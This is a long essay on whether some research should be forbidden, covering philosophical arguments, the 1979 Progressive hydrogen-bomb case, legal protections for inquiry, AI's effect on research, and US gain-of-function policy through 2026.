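A related reply is that nobody can weigh the value of knowledge that does not yet exist. A censor could not have foreseen that two German scientists studying digestion in 1889 would remove a dog's pancreas and come upon the cause of diabetes, which led to insulin. Nor could a censor have foreseen that biologists studying how bacteria resist viruses would discover the enzymes that later made gene splicing possible.

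This is a good reason not to veto basic research, but it is less convincing against Sinsheimer's examples. Someone looking for a cheaper way to separate isotopes knows roughly what success would mean. The possibility of a lucky discovery does not justify dangerous research either. Doctors developed an early chemotherapy drug from mustard gas, but Heather Douglas told New Humanist that nobody would claim chemotherapy could only have come from chemical weapons.

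Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, rejected the simplest principle on each side. Absolute freedom of inquiry would allow a researcher to feed plutonium to small children. A rule against any research that might cause a catastrophe would stop nearly all science, since any new chemical could turn out to be an uncontrollable carcinogen. Forgoing research might also lead to catastrophe. For example, if the climate changed, people might need to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine. The philosopher Carl Cohen had argued in 1977 that anyone who wants to stop a line of research should state a general principle for doing so and accept whatever else it would forbid.

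Stich suggested breaking a feared disaster into the steps that would lead to it. For a recombinant DNA experiment to cause an epidemic by accident, somebody has to make a dangerous bacterium, and it then has to escape, survive outdoors and outcompete other microbes. Scientists can measure the chances of escape and survival. If each were 1 in 1,000, the risk of an epidemic would be at most 1 in a million, however much experts disagreed about the other steps. For the other steps, Stich would use the highest estimate that a responsible scientist gives.

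This method works well for accidents but less well for Sinsheimer's examples, because no experiment can measure how a society will react to a discovery. It is also unreliable for deliberate misuse. An attacker would choose a bacterium that survives and carry it out of the laboratory, so the steps that make an accident unlikely would give much less protection.

David Baltimore, a biologist who had signed the Berg letter, tried to avoid such forecasts in *Limiting science* (1978). He thought society should determine the pace of basic science but leave its directions to scientists, so that legislators would not have to guess which discoveries were dangerous. Under his plan, though, they could not do what Sinsheimer wanted, which was to delay a dangerous line of work without also delaying useful research.

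### What scientific freedom is for

In *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom*, Bayertz (2006) remarks that people usually take the principle of scientific freedom for granted and seldom try to justify it. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt does try to justify it in his German book *Die Freiheit der Forschung*. He denies that knowledge is valuable in itself and defends the freedom of research as a means to other important goods, which society should never give up lightly.

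In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) examines two defenses of free inquiry. One is that science progresses more efficiently when researchers choose their own approaches. The other is that citizens need knowledge that does not depend on those in power, so they can form their own political views. He concludes that an appeal to scientific freedom should start a public debate about the aims and means of science and should never be used to end one.

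These defenses protect some research more than others. A ban on a whole field leaves scientists fewer other approaches than a ban on one narrow question. Voters need studies of gun deaths to judge gun laws, but they hardly need instructions for making a nerve agent. The political defense is less helpful when findings might damage the standing of some citizens. *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2022) raises this concern about research on cognitive differences between groups.

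Freedom of inquiry has never been complete. Funders, universities and companies, which have limited knowledge and their own interests, choose some questions over others. A veto makes such a choice explicit, so it matters who decides and whether those affected have a say. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), Marc Lappé, a California health official, said that basic research could flourish only when unregulated. He still wanted regulation to remain possible, so that people whose health or rights were at risk could act. He also told legislators that they could refuse to base policy on even a solid finding if the policy would compromise human values. Such a refusal would limit only the government's use of a discovery.

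### Lekka-Kowalik's three conditions

A middle position is that no topic is forbidden in itself but that starting any inquiry is partly a moral decision. Lekka-Kowalik, in *Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?*, defends it against two common arguments. Facts may be morally neutral, she writes, but looking for them is an act, and acts can be wrong. Truth may also be valuable in itself, but a valuable goal does not justify every way of reaching it. She describes three conditions under which an inquiry could be wrong even if its methods were acceptable and nobody misused the results:

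- **The inquiry threatens a higher value.** Jurors who know that a researcher is watching may reach a different verdict, even if they agreed to the study.
- **The knowledge would destroy people's privacy.** Suppose scientists found a visible reflex that always gives away a lie.
- **People are not ready for the knowledge.** Her example is an equation that predicts the day a person will die, barring accident or disease.

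The jury example is close to a real veto. In the 1950s, researchers from the University of Chicago recorded several juries in Kansas with the judges' permission. After a public outcry, Congress made it a crime to record or observe the deliberations of federal juries. The ban has been easy to enforce because the courts control the jury room. Researchers have used mock juries instead, and can now also simulate deliberations with AI models without affecting any trial. But they cannot fully check the simulations without listening to real juries.

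In the other two examples, the volunteers' consent does not solve the problem, because the results would apply to everyone. Huntington's disease, which is inherited and fatal, is a partial test of Lekka-Kowalik's worry. Since 1993, a genetic test has been able to show who will develop it, but most people at risk have chosen not to take it. They can refuse because the test needs a blood sample, but a stranger could make a prediction from their photographs or old medical records without their consent. AI is good at finding patterns in such data. So a rule to protect people at risk would have to control the data or the use of the prediction.

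One objection is that humanity eventually adapts to any knowledge. Lekka-Kowalik replies that adapting is not the same as being better off. Breeders might create animals that tolerate cramped cages, but many people would doubt that breeders should. She offers no formula for deciding and relies on scientists with some training in philosophy. Such training could improve the judgment of people who already want to act well, but it would not restrain anyone else.

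### Bans that stop too much

Legislators often write bans on research badly. After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, bills in five US states defined human cloning in a way that seemed to cover identical twins but not the technique that had produced Dolly. A 2004 measure against genetically modified organisms in Mendocino County, California, described DNA as a protein. Bans are also hard to extend across borders. Every government on record at the United Nations opposed cloning people, but an attempt at a global ban failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medicine.

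These failures are a reason to write narrow laws, but they do not show that bans never work. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Technical difficulty and weak demand probably helped.

Douglas told New Humanist that a defensible ban should be precise and known to everyone, and that people should be free to ask whether it is still needed. Her favorite example is the French Academy of Sciences, which decided in the 1770s to consider no more papers on perpetual motion machines. Everybody knew what the rule covered, and it did not stop inventors from working on the machines.

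Her example of a bad ban is the Dickey Amendment, a 1996 law against promoting gun control that the Centers for Disease Control read as a ban on research. Its text did not mention research, but Congress also took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries. In response, officials largely stopped funding the subject. Jay Dickey, the Arkansas congressman the law is named after, later called for the research to resume, and Congress provided new money for it from 2020. In New Humanist's account, the misreading prevented 20 years of research that might have saved lives. A vague rule about advocacy thus restrained scientists more effectively than many explicit bans on research.

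### What scientists avoid without being told

Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 American academics about such unwritten limits and published the results in *Science* in 2005. Half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules, according to CBS News. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* explains that the unspoken rules may be worse because people can see formal rules and campaign to change them.

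Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, give a fuller account of the same interviews, which took place in 2002 and 2003. The researchers drew names at random from highly ranked departments and from lists of federally funded drug and alcohol researchers. They approached 95 people, and 43% took part: ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six workplace psychologists and one computer scientist. At the end, the interviewer asked for their views on four statements:

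| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists should seek and report the truth whatever its ethical, legal, moral and social implications | 68% | 12% |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how | 56% | 37% |
| Editors should reject papers whose data came from unethical methods | 88% | 10% |
| Editors should reject papers whose results clash with social norms | 5% | 90% |

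So most of them accepted limits on methods but not on conclusions, though they behaved more cautiously than these answers suggest. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of getting into trouble, and they learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues. One drug and alcohol researcher described a colleague who was studying whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. The state withdrew the funding when a council on drug and alcohol abuse found out, and the colleague left the field. The researcher considered such studies ethical but "unwise" in the United States.

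In a later study, Kempner surveyed scientists whose grants had become a political target. After Congress rejected an amendment against some of their research in 2003, the National Institutes of Health reviewed more than 200 grants, most on behavior that affects the spread of HIV. The agency defended every grant, and none lost its funding. Even so, about half of the 82 scientists who responded said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics.

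These studies are small and rely on what scientists say about themselves, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. They cannot show what the abandoned research would have found, but they suggest that even a veto that formally fails can stop research. Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) reports on a paper by Cory Clark and 38 co-authors, who conclude that scientists often drive censorship themselves, partly to protect their careers but also out of kindness to colleagues and concern for society.

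### When inquiry is cheap

AI weakens Sinsheimer's remedy more than his warning. He wanted to stop dangerous knowledge at the research stage because its use was harder to control. When an AI model can answer a question overnight, controlling the use of the answer is often easier than controlling the research. Thousands of people can ask how to enrich uranium, but they still need uranium and precisely made machines. A veto on asking would therefore achieve less than controls on materials. Neither kind of control is likely to work for long on knowledge that people can use immediately, such as the details of a flaw in widely used software.

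The order of discoveries is also harder to control when AI agents can search so widely. They may reach a dangerous result while looking for something else, much as they found Anthropic's CRISPR-like system while pursuing a tangent. Sinsheimer's wish for prevention to keep pace with prediction may still be achievable, but probably more by speeding up protective research than by delaying other research.

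Cheap research also affects the replies to Sinsheimer to different degrees. Mill's point about fallibility does not depend on what research costs, so it is as strong as before. The argument from lucky discoveries is a little weaker, because cheap searching makes it easier to reach a benefit by another route. Baltimore's arrangement is weakened most, because legislators cannot set the pace of research through their budgets if research costs almost nothing.

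Wilholt's efficiency argument depends on many people pursuing different ideas. If most of them use models from the same few companies, they may get similar suggestions and run into the same refusals. His political argument then becomes more important, because a company that blocks a topic can cut millions of citizens off from it at once. AI could also help scientists like those Kempner interviewed by letting them explore a sensitive question in private, though they would still have to put their names to the results.

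### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gave Sinsheimer's worry its best-known modern form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot undo an invention once it has been made.

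Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials such as glass and metal. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that bombs would need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, a few people willing to use them could have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them too. By devastation, he means harm at least as bad as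 the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade.

Bostrom agrees with Sinsheimer that institutions may be too weak to handle some discoveries, but he is less confident that holding discoveries back would work. He thinks a general halt to technology is neither realistic nor desirable, although slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could help. A more general solution would need very effective policing and global governance. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings for signs that somebody is building a weapon.

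Critics object that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes each technology look dangerous or safe on its own. People also invent defenses, and a pathogen that would devastate a country without vaccines might do far less harm in one that can make them within weeks. Bostrom can reply that some attacks may be too fast for any defense. But whether such attacks will become possible is an empirical question, and the lack of a black ball so far is weak evidence either way. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. Stich's objection to the doomsday argument also applies here, since a mere possibility of catastrophe cannot justify every measure against it.

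Another criticism is that mass surveillance and world government, meant to prevent a catastrophe, could themselves be catastrophic. A government able to watch everyone could suppress its opponents and hide its mistakes, and a world government would leave people nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. Cheap AI makes it more serious, because mass surveillance no longer needs millions of human watchers. To enforce a veto at the first step of research, a state would have to look inside people's computers. Sinsheimer doubted that science could thrive under similar control.

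## The hydrogen bomb article and the right to inquire

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. He had pieced the explanation together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine opposed nuclear secrecy and wanted to show its readers how little about the bomb was still secret.

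In late February, the managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and on March 8 the government sued.

### Secret from the start

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information about nuclear weapons is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't exempt what private citizens work out for themselves, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, it covers a weapon design from the moment a physicist thinks of it. The Act doesn't forbid her to think of the design, but she may not share it if she has reason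 to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help another country.

The government wanted a prior restraint, a legal order that blocks publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust such orders, partly because the public never sees the censored material and so cannot judge whether the censor was right. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed an order only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

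The judge in Milwaukee, Robert Warren, decided that the article met even that test. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he conceded that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and only five countries had the weapon. He relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, while a mistaken decision to allow publication might lead to nuclear war.

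Stich's objection to banning whatever might end in disaster applies here too, though Warren had some evidence that the danger was more than a bare possibility. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War, swore that the article's main concepts did not appear in the public literature. But other experts suggested, in a passage reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public documents by ordinary reasoning.

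Warren also saw no plausible reason why a public debate needed the technical details. He missed part of the magazine's point. Its editors claimed that nuclear secrecy was an illusion, and the details were their evidence.

The government's most far-reaching claim was that public facts can become secret when somebody puts them together. Warren didn't have to rely on this claim alone, because he found some concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also said that a court should consider the skill that went into the article, since Morland had to recognize which information was relevant and to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren compared him with the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

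AI agents can now do some of this gathering and guessing, which makes scattered facts more dangerous. But it also makes an order against a single author less useful, because many other people could ask an agent for the same synthesis.

### Why the case settled so little

The magazine could not print the article for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Meanwhile, other people kept finding the same information. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own article on thermonuclear weapons, without contacting *The Progressive*. In a recording broadcast by MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said the court order barred him from even telling people whether the reporter had got it right. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library,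 where a classification error had put it.

In September, a Madison newspaper printed a long letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

The veto delayed one article by about eight months and drew far more attention to it than it would otherwise have had. There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a bomb, though a country that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

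The government withdrew days after an appeals court heard arguments, so that court never ruled. The trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts, and no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional or whether a collection of public facts can be secret. The rule is still in force, and its wording seems to cover a weapon design produced by an AI model, since the definition does not depend on who or what came up with the data. But it is unclear who would count as having disclosed the design, the company that never saw it or the user who asked for it and might have told nobody. No court appears to have considered this question.

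### Speech and experiment in American law

Nobody tried to stop Morland from reading, calculating or interviewing people. The First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, covers most of what happens at the first step of research and at publication. It is much less clear whether it covers experiments. *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* points out that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed whether there is a constitutional right to do research. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom McDonald quotes, called the law on the question "ill-developed".

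Robertson (1978) made the best-known case for a right to inquire in *Scientist's Right to Research*. He argued that if the Constitution protects the spread of ideas, it must also protect the work that produces them, since a government could otherwise censor a finding by preventing anyone from making it. On his view, the government may protect people's health and safety by regulating how scientists work, but it may not ban a study because it dislikes what the study would reveal.

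One objection is that almost any act can produce information. A burglar who reads the files in an office learns something, but that doesn't protect burglary. McDonald concludes that the First Amendment contains no right to research as such, though it protects scientific expression, including against rules that restrict it only indirectly. Keane also argues for more limited protection in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*.

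Robertson accepted safety rules, and his critics accept that a government may not use safety as a pretext for suppressing ideas. They disagree mainly about experiments that are harmless in themselves but whose results the government fears. Sinsheimer wanted scientists to leave this kind of research alone, and the courts have given no clear answer about it.

Research that only analyzes data has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs. The Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. The case was not about science, but this reasoning would help someone who wanted to search a database for an unwelcome pattern.

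A state can also create a right of its own. Keane describes how California's voters put a right to do stem cell research into the state constitution in 2004, along with $3 billion in funding. The right protects scientists from state legislators but not from a federal ban. Governments can avoid many of these protections by attaching conditions to research grants.

### Computer code as speech

Computer code is a harder case, because people can read it and machines can run it. In the 1970s, the National Security Agency tried to review cryptography papers before publication, and by the 1990s US export rules required a license to put strong encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed with him that the source code was speech and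 that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did, and there was no final ruling, as with *The Progressive*.

Other appeals courts did reach a ruling:

- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
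- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at what it expressed.

The second ruling matters more for dangerous research because it suggests that the government has more freedom to restrict information that a machine can act on directly. An open-weight AI model is an extreme example, since it consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. Its developers can argue that publishing it shares knowledge with other researchers, and a government can argue that people download it to use it. No court appears to have decided which argument is right.

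### Research freedom in Europe

Germany protects research more explicitly. Under Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, "research and teaching shall be free". The Federal Constitutional Court has defined science as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, so the right does not belong only to professors. Because the article lists no exceptions, a government that wants to limit research must point to something else the constitution protects, such as human dignity, life or health.

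In practice, that leaves legislators considerable room to restrict research. German law makes much research on human embryos a crime. In 1978, the court upheld a law in the state of Hesse that required university scientists to report findings that could seriously endanger people if misused, though it interpreted the duty narrowly. In 2010, it upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, accepting that legislators may act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is.

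Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights likewise states that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". But the Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's highest court used the article against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest, but only because trade rules brought the dispute within EU law. The Charter might not cover a purely national ban on a research topic.

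In early December 2026, the European Commission proposed the European Research Area Act, which would go further. Maassen and Palmowski (2026) report in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* that it would guarantee researchers the freedom to choose their own questions and methods, and to draw conclusions that the authorities dislike. Public authorities could not require "political or ideological approval" of research questions. The act would not entitle researchers to funding, and universities could still close a line of research, provided academics had a meaningful part in making such decisions.

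The proposal would probably protect a historian whose topic embarrasses a minister. Whether it would protect a biologist is less clear, because a government that bans a topic as dangerous can deny that its reasons are political. The text may also change. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can only now begin to discuss it. Earlier that year, the European Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* asked for a separate law on freedom of research, with its own legal basis.

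### A human right to science

More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, though the United States has signed but not ratified it. Under Article 15, governments must respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", and everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, explained what this means in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The right includes taking part in science, even for people who aren't professional scientists. Governments should actively help ordinary people do research. Scientists may set the aims and methods of their work and, in principle, publish the results.

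How readily the committee accepts a limit depends on what a government wants to limit. Rules on how research is done can be necessary to protect the dignity, physical integrity and consent of the people studied, and rules on applications can keep products safe. But a government that limits the content of research has a "strict burden of justification". The committee also thinks the precautionary principle, under which governments act against serious harm before the science is certain, applies more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself.

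Its main example of a doubtful veto is the restriction on drug research. International treaties class some drugs as harmful and without medical value, which hinders the studies that might show the classification is wrong. The committee points out that some of these classifications had little scientific support, and that there is credible evidence that cannabis helps with certain epilepsies.

The committee's comments carry weight but are not binding, and courts have rarely enforced the right. In *The Human Right to Science*, Plozza (2026) argues that courts could enforce it fully.

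### How a court would test a ban

Courts in Germany, the EU and many other places judge a limit on a right by its proportionality, and the committee uses a similar test. A judge asks roughly four questions:

1. Does the ban have a legitimate aim?
2. Would it actually help to achieve that aim?
3. Is there a milder measure that would work about as well?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the burden on the right?

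Suppose a government worries about a fungus that attacks wheat. Breeders have given wheat genes that resist the fungus, and someone might find out which changes would let it overcome all of those genes. A saboteur could use this knowledge to destroy harvests, but breeders need it to stay ahead of natural mutations. Protecting the food supply is clearly a legitimate aim, so the case depends on the other three questions.

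A ban on asking the question would probably fail, because anyone with public genetic data and a capable AI model could investigate in private or from another country. The ban would mostly stop law-abiding breeders. Enforcing it would also mean inspecting people's computers and conversations, which would heavily burden many people who have nothing to do with wheat. Controlling samples of the fungus would be less restrictive and probably more effective.

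A ban on growing altered strains has much better prospects. The work needs living fungus and somewhere to grow it, so inspectors could find at least some violations. An escape could also do harm even if everyone meant well. The government would have difficulty with the third question, because if sealed laboratories are safe enough, a judge might reject a total ban but accept a licensing system.

The effect of a ban on publishing the results is the hardest to predict. A ban could help if few people could repeat the work, but it would be useless if the answer were already in a library, as in the 1979 Milwaukee case. A judge would ask whether the researchers could publish the general finding and give the details only to breeders. The researchers could then still criticize the government's policy, but other scientists could not fully check the result.

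American judges do not use this test by name, but they ask similar questions when a law restricts speech because of its content. They would be even more hostile to the ban on publication, but probably more relaxed about the ban on experiments, since it is uncertain whether experimenting involves any constitutional right.

AI makes the second question awkward for governments. As it becomes easier for anyone to work out a dangerous answer, a government has more reason to want a ban but more difficulty showing that the ban would work. Warren thought even a brief delay was useful, and a government could argue the same. But it would need some evidence of how long the delay would last and what it would do with the time.

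### Whose right is it when an AI does the research?

No known court decision recognizes an AI system as having a right to inquire. The UN committee adopts a definition of science as an enterprise of "humankind". American appeals courts have held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law or an author under copyright law. Those decisions interpreted particular statutes, so they do not settle the constitutional question. A court would probably still look for a person whose rights were at stake, most obviously the company that made the system or the person using it.

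Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment usually protects what AI models produce. They reasoned that companies shape their models' answers, and that users have their own rights to receive information and to use AI to compose what they want to say. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that a company neither chooses nor knows what its model will tell a particular user, so the answer is not the company's speech, and governments should be able to regulate dangerous answers.

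A federal judge in Florida faced part of this dispute in May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company, Character.AI, to invoke its users' right to receive the output. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

For research, the user's claim seems stronger than the company's. Someone who asks an AI model why a disease spreads is inquiring much like someone who asks a librarian, whether or not the model's reply counts as speech. Salib's argument is weaker against the user's claim because it is mainly about who is speaking.

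A harder question is whether limiting a tool also limits its user's inquiry. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. The newspapers could still print what they liked, but the special tax burdened the press. The UN committee considers it one of a state's most basic duties to remove rules that unjustifiably limit people's access to scientific services and information. A law that made AI companies refuse all questions about a subject would be open to both objections.

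But governments already restrict many research tools. A physicist needs a license for most radioactive material, and few people regard this as censorship. The license is required because the material is dangerous, not because of what she might learn from it. By this reasoning, a general limit on computing power would be easier to defend than a list of banned questions, even though it might hold back far more research. Rules for a laboratory run by AI agents should be even easier to defend, because a spilled pathogen is equally dangerous whoever planned the experiment.

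A government could also argue that people denied an AI model's help can still read, think and ask colleagues. That argument is reasonable while AI is a convenience, but it gets weaker as research comes to depend on AI, and it is weakest for amateurs, who may have no colleagues to ask. Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, though, so a user has a much weaker case against a company that refuses on its own initiative.

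The user has a weaker claim to a right to inquire when an agent chooses its own questions, as one did in Anthropic's enzyme search. A government might forbid developers to let agents start certain lines of research on their own, while leaving people free to ask about the same subjects. Such a rule would interfere less with people's freedom of inquiry and might prevent some accidental discoveries, but it would not stop a person who already knew what to ask.

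## Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Limits on research are easiest to defend in court when they apply to a hazardous experiment. In the United States, the longest argument over such a limit in recent years has been about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this research, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, is harmless. The disputed kind makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Since 2011, US officials have tried to control this kind of research, first through publication and then through funding.

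### Two bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could begin to spread easily between people, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

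The US government objected only after both teams had done the experiments and written their papers. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, recommended withholding key details. It feared that somebody could use them to make and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The next month, flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to this kind of work. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the halt lasted a year.

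The board changed its mind much sooner. After receiving more data from the authors, it met again in March 2012 and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12–6 for publishing Fouchier's paper after further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). KFF reported the board's explanation that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would "immediately enable misuse". The board had also seen security information and unpublished data about the disease, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), so outsiders could not fully check its reasoning. The word "immediately" made the test easy to pass. A method that takes a skilled team two years to copy would pass, and AI may shorten that time.

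The board could only advise. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the board's new advice in April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The Dutch government granted a license a week later, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The only veto with legal force came from a law written mainly for exports of sensitive goods. A successful veto would have kept the method from other people, but the two laboratories would still have had the viruses.

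### From publication to funding

The government then tried to identify such projects earlier. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the government's first policy on dual-use research to March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review of the papers. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

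The pause ended in 2017, when a new framework let funding resume if a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. But the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. The panel saw only what the funding agencies sent it, so the agency that paid for an experiment also decided whether it needed a review. Critics complain that the panel never reviewed US-funded experiments on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which had continued during the pause. NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition.

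The Covid-19 pandemic increased the pressure for stricter rules, partly because some people believe the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory. The advisory board proposed much wider oversight. Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024) objected in a virology journal that its proposals would slow research and leave the world less prepared for a pandemic, without making anyone safer. The policy the White House released in May 2024 was narrower than the proposals but covered more experiments than before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Funding agencies still decided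 which experiments needed the extra review.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) lists the order's other main demands:

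- an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight
- a suspension of such research in the United States, at least until the new policy was ready
- a strategy for research that the federal government does not fund

In July 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Almost none involved viruses, so even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the best-known critics, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. He counted dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that NIH should have stopped. If he is right, the veto missed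 the research it was mainly meant to stop because it relied on reports from people who disagreed with it.

The replacement policy was due on September 2, 2025, but the White House did not approve it until July 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the drafts, said officials had argued about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

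### The seven outcomes

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, covers far more organisms than earlier rules, which relied on lists of pathogens. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials. Research on such an agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and might lead to at least one of seven outcomes:

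1. The agent becomes more harmful. The policy also puts the creation of mirror organisms here.
2. The agent disrupts a useful immune response, or a vaccine against it works less well.
3. The agent resists drugs or other measures against it, or is harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. The agent infects different species or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
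7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The H5N1 experiments would fit the fourth outcome, and recreating the 1918 influenza virus, as US scientists have already done, would fit the seventh. The condition about serious consequences is essential because the seven outcomes alone would include a lot of routine work. For example, biologists often give harmless laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to see which cells have taken up new DNA.

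The policy also restricts research abroad, which makes four categories in all:

| Category | What puts research in it | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | It "could potentially result in" a listed outcome | Possible after independent review |
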